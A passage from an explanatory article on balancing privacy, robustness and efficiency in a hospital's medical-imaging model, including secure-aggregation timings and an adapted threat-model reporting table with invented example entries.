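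Hospitals may do best to accept a longer computing time. Allouah and colleagues cite a system that computes a trimmed mean of encrypted updates. With nine participants and a model of 713,000 parameters, one round took just over two minutes, or 39 seconds when the server used only a sample of the participants. A thousand rounds would take about 35 hours, or 11 hours with sampling. That is far too slow for a keyboard model trained on millions of phones, but a few hospitals that retrain once a year could easily wait. They would still need DP for the finished model.

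Counting accuracy as part of "efficiency" is a more serious problem, because it puts missed tumours in the same category as slow computation. The advice is useful as a reminder to state openly what a design gives up. For choosing a design, setting a minimum for each property works better, since a system that is adequate on all three may be preferable to one that excels at two.

Their reporting template is more useful than the choice of two. Owners use it to report privacy, robustness and efficiency side by side, and to describe the threat model in five fields. One of their sample entries gives "5% membership inference accuracy", which is unclear because random guessing is right 50% of the time in the usual test. Reporting the attack's true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate avoids this problem. The table below adapts the template to the hospital's choice of design A and adds rows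 for evasion, outside controls and review.

| Item | The hospital's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Attacker's capabilities | Controls up to 1% of training images; can't query the classifier |
| Collusion | None between clinics |
| Trusted parties | Hospital IT staff and the scanner's maker |
| Acceptable failure | Tumour detection no lower than 90% |
| What the tests covered | Clean images, small perturbations, one visible trigger |
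| Privacy | No DP guarantee; 8% of members caught at 0.1% FPR if someone gains access |
| Poisoning | 90% backdoor success with 1% poison |
| Evasion | 10% accuracy under small perturbations |
| Efficiency | Ordinary training time; no accuracy lost to defences |
| Controls relied on | Signed images, second readers, staff-only access |
| Review | Every year, and before sharing the weights, adding a data source or leaving low-scoring images unread |

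The entries for privacy, poisoning and evasion are all poor, so the design is defensible only while the controls work. NCSC recommends that every model and dataset have a named owner responsible for its whole life cycle. This owner should check the controls at each review.
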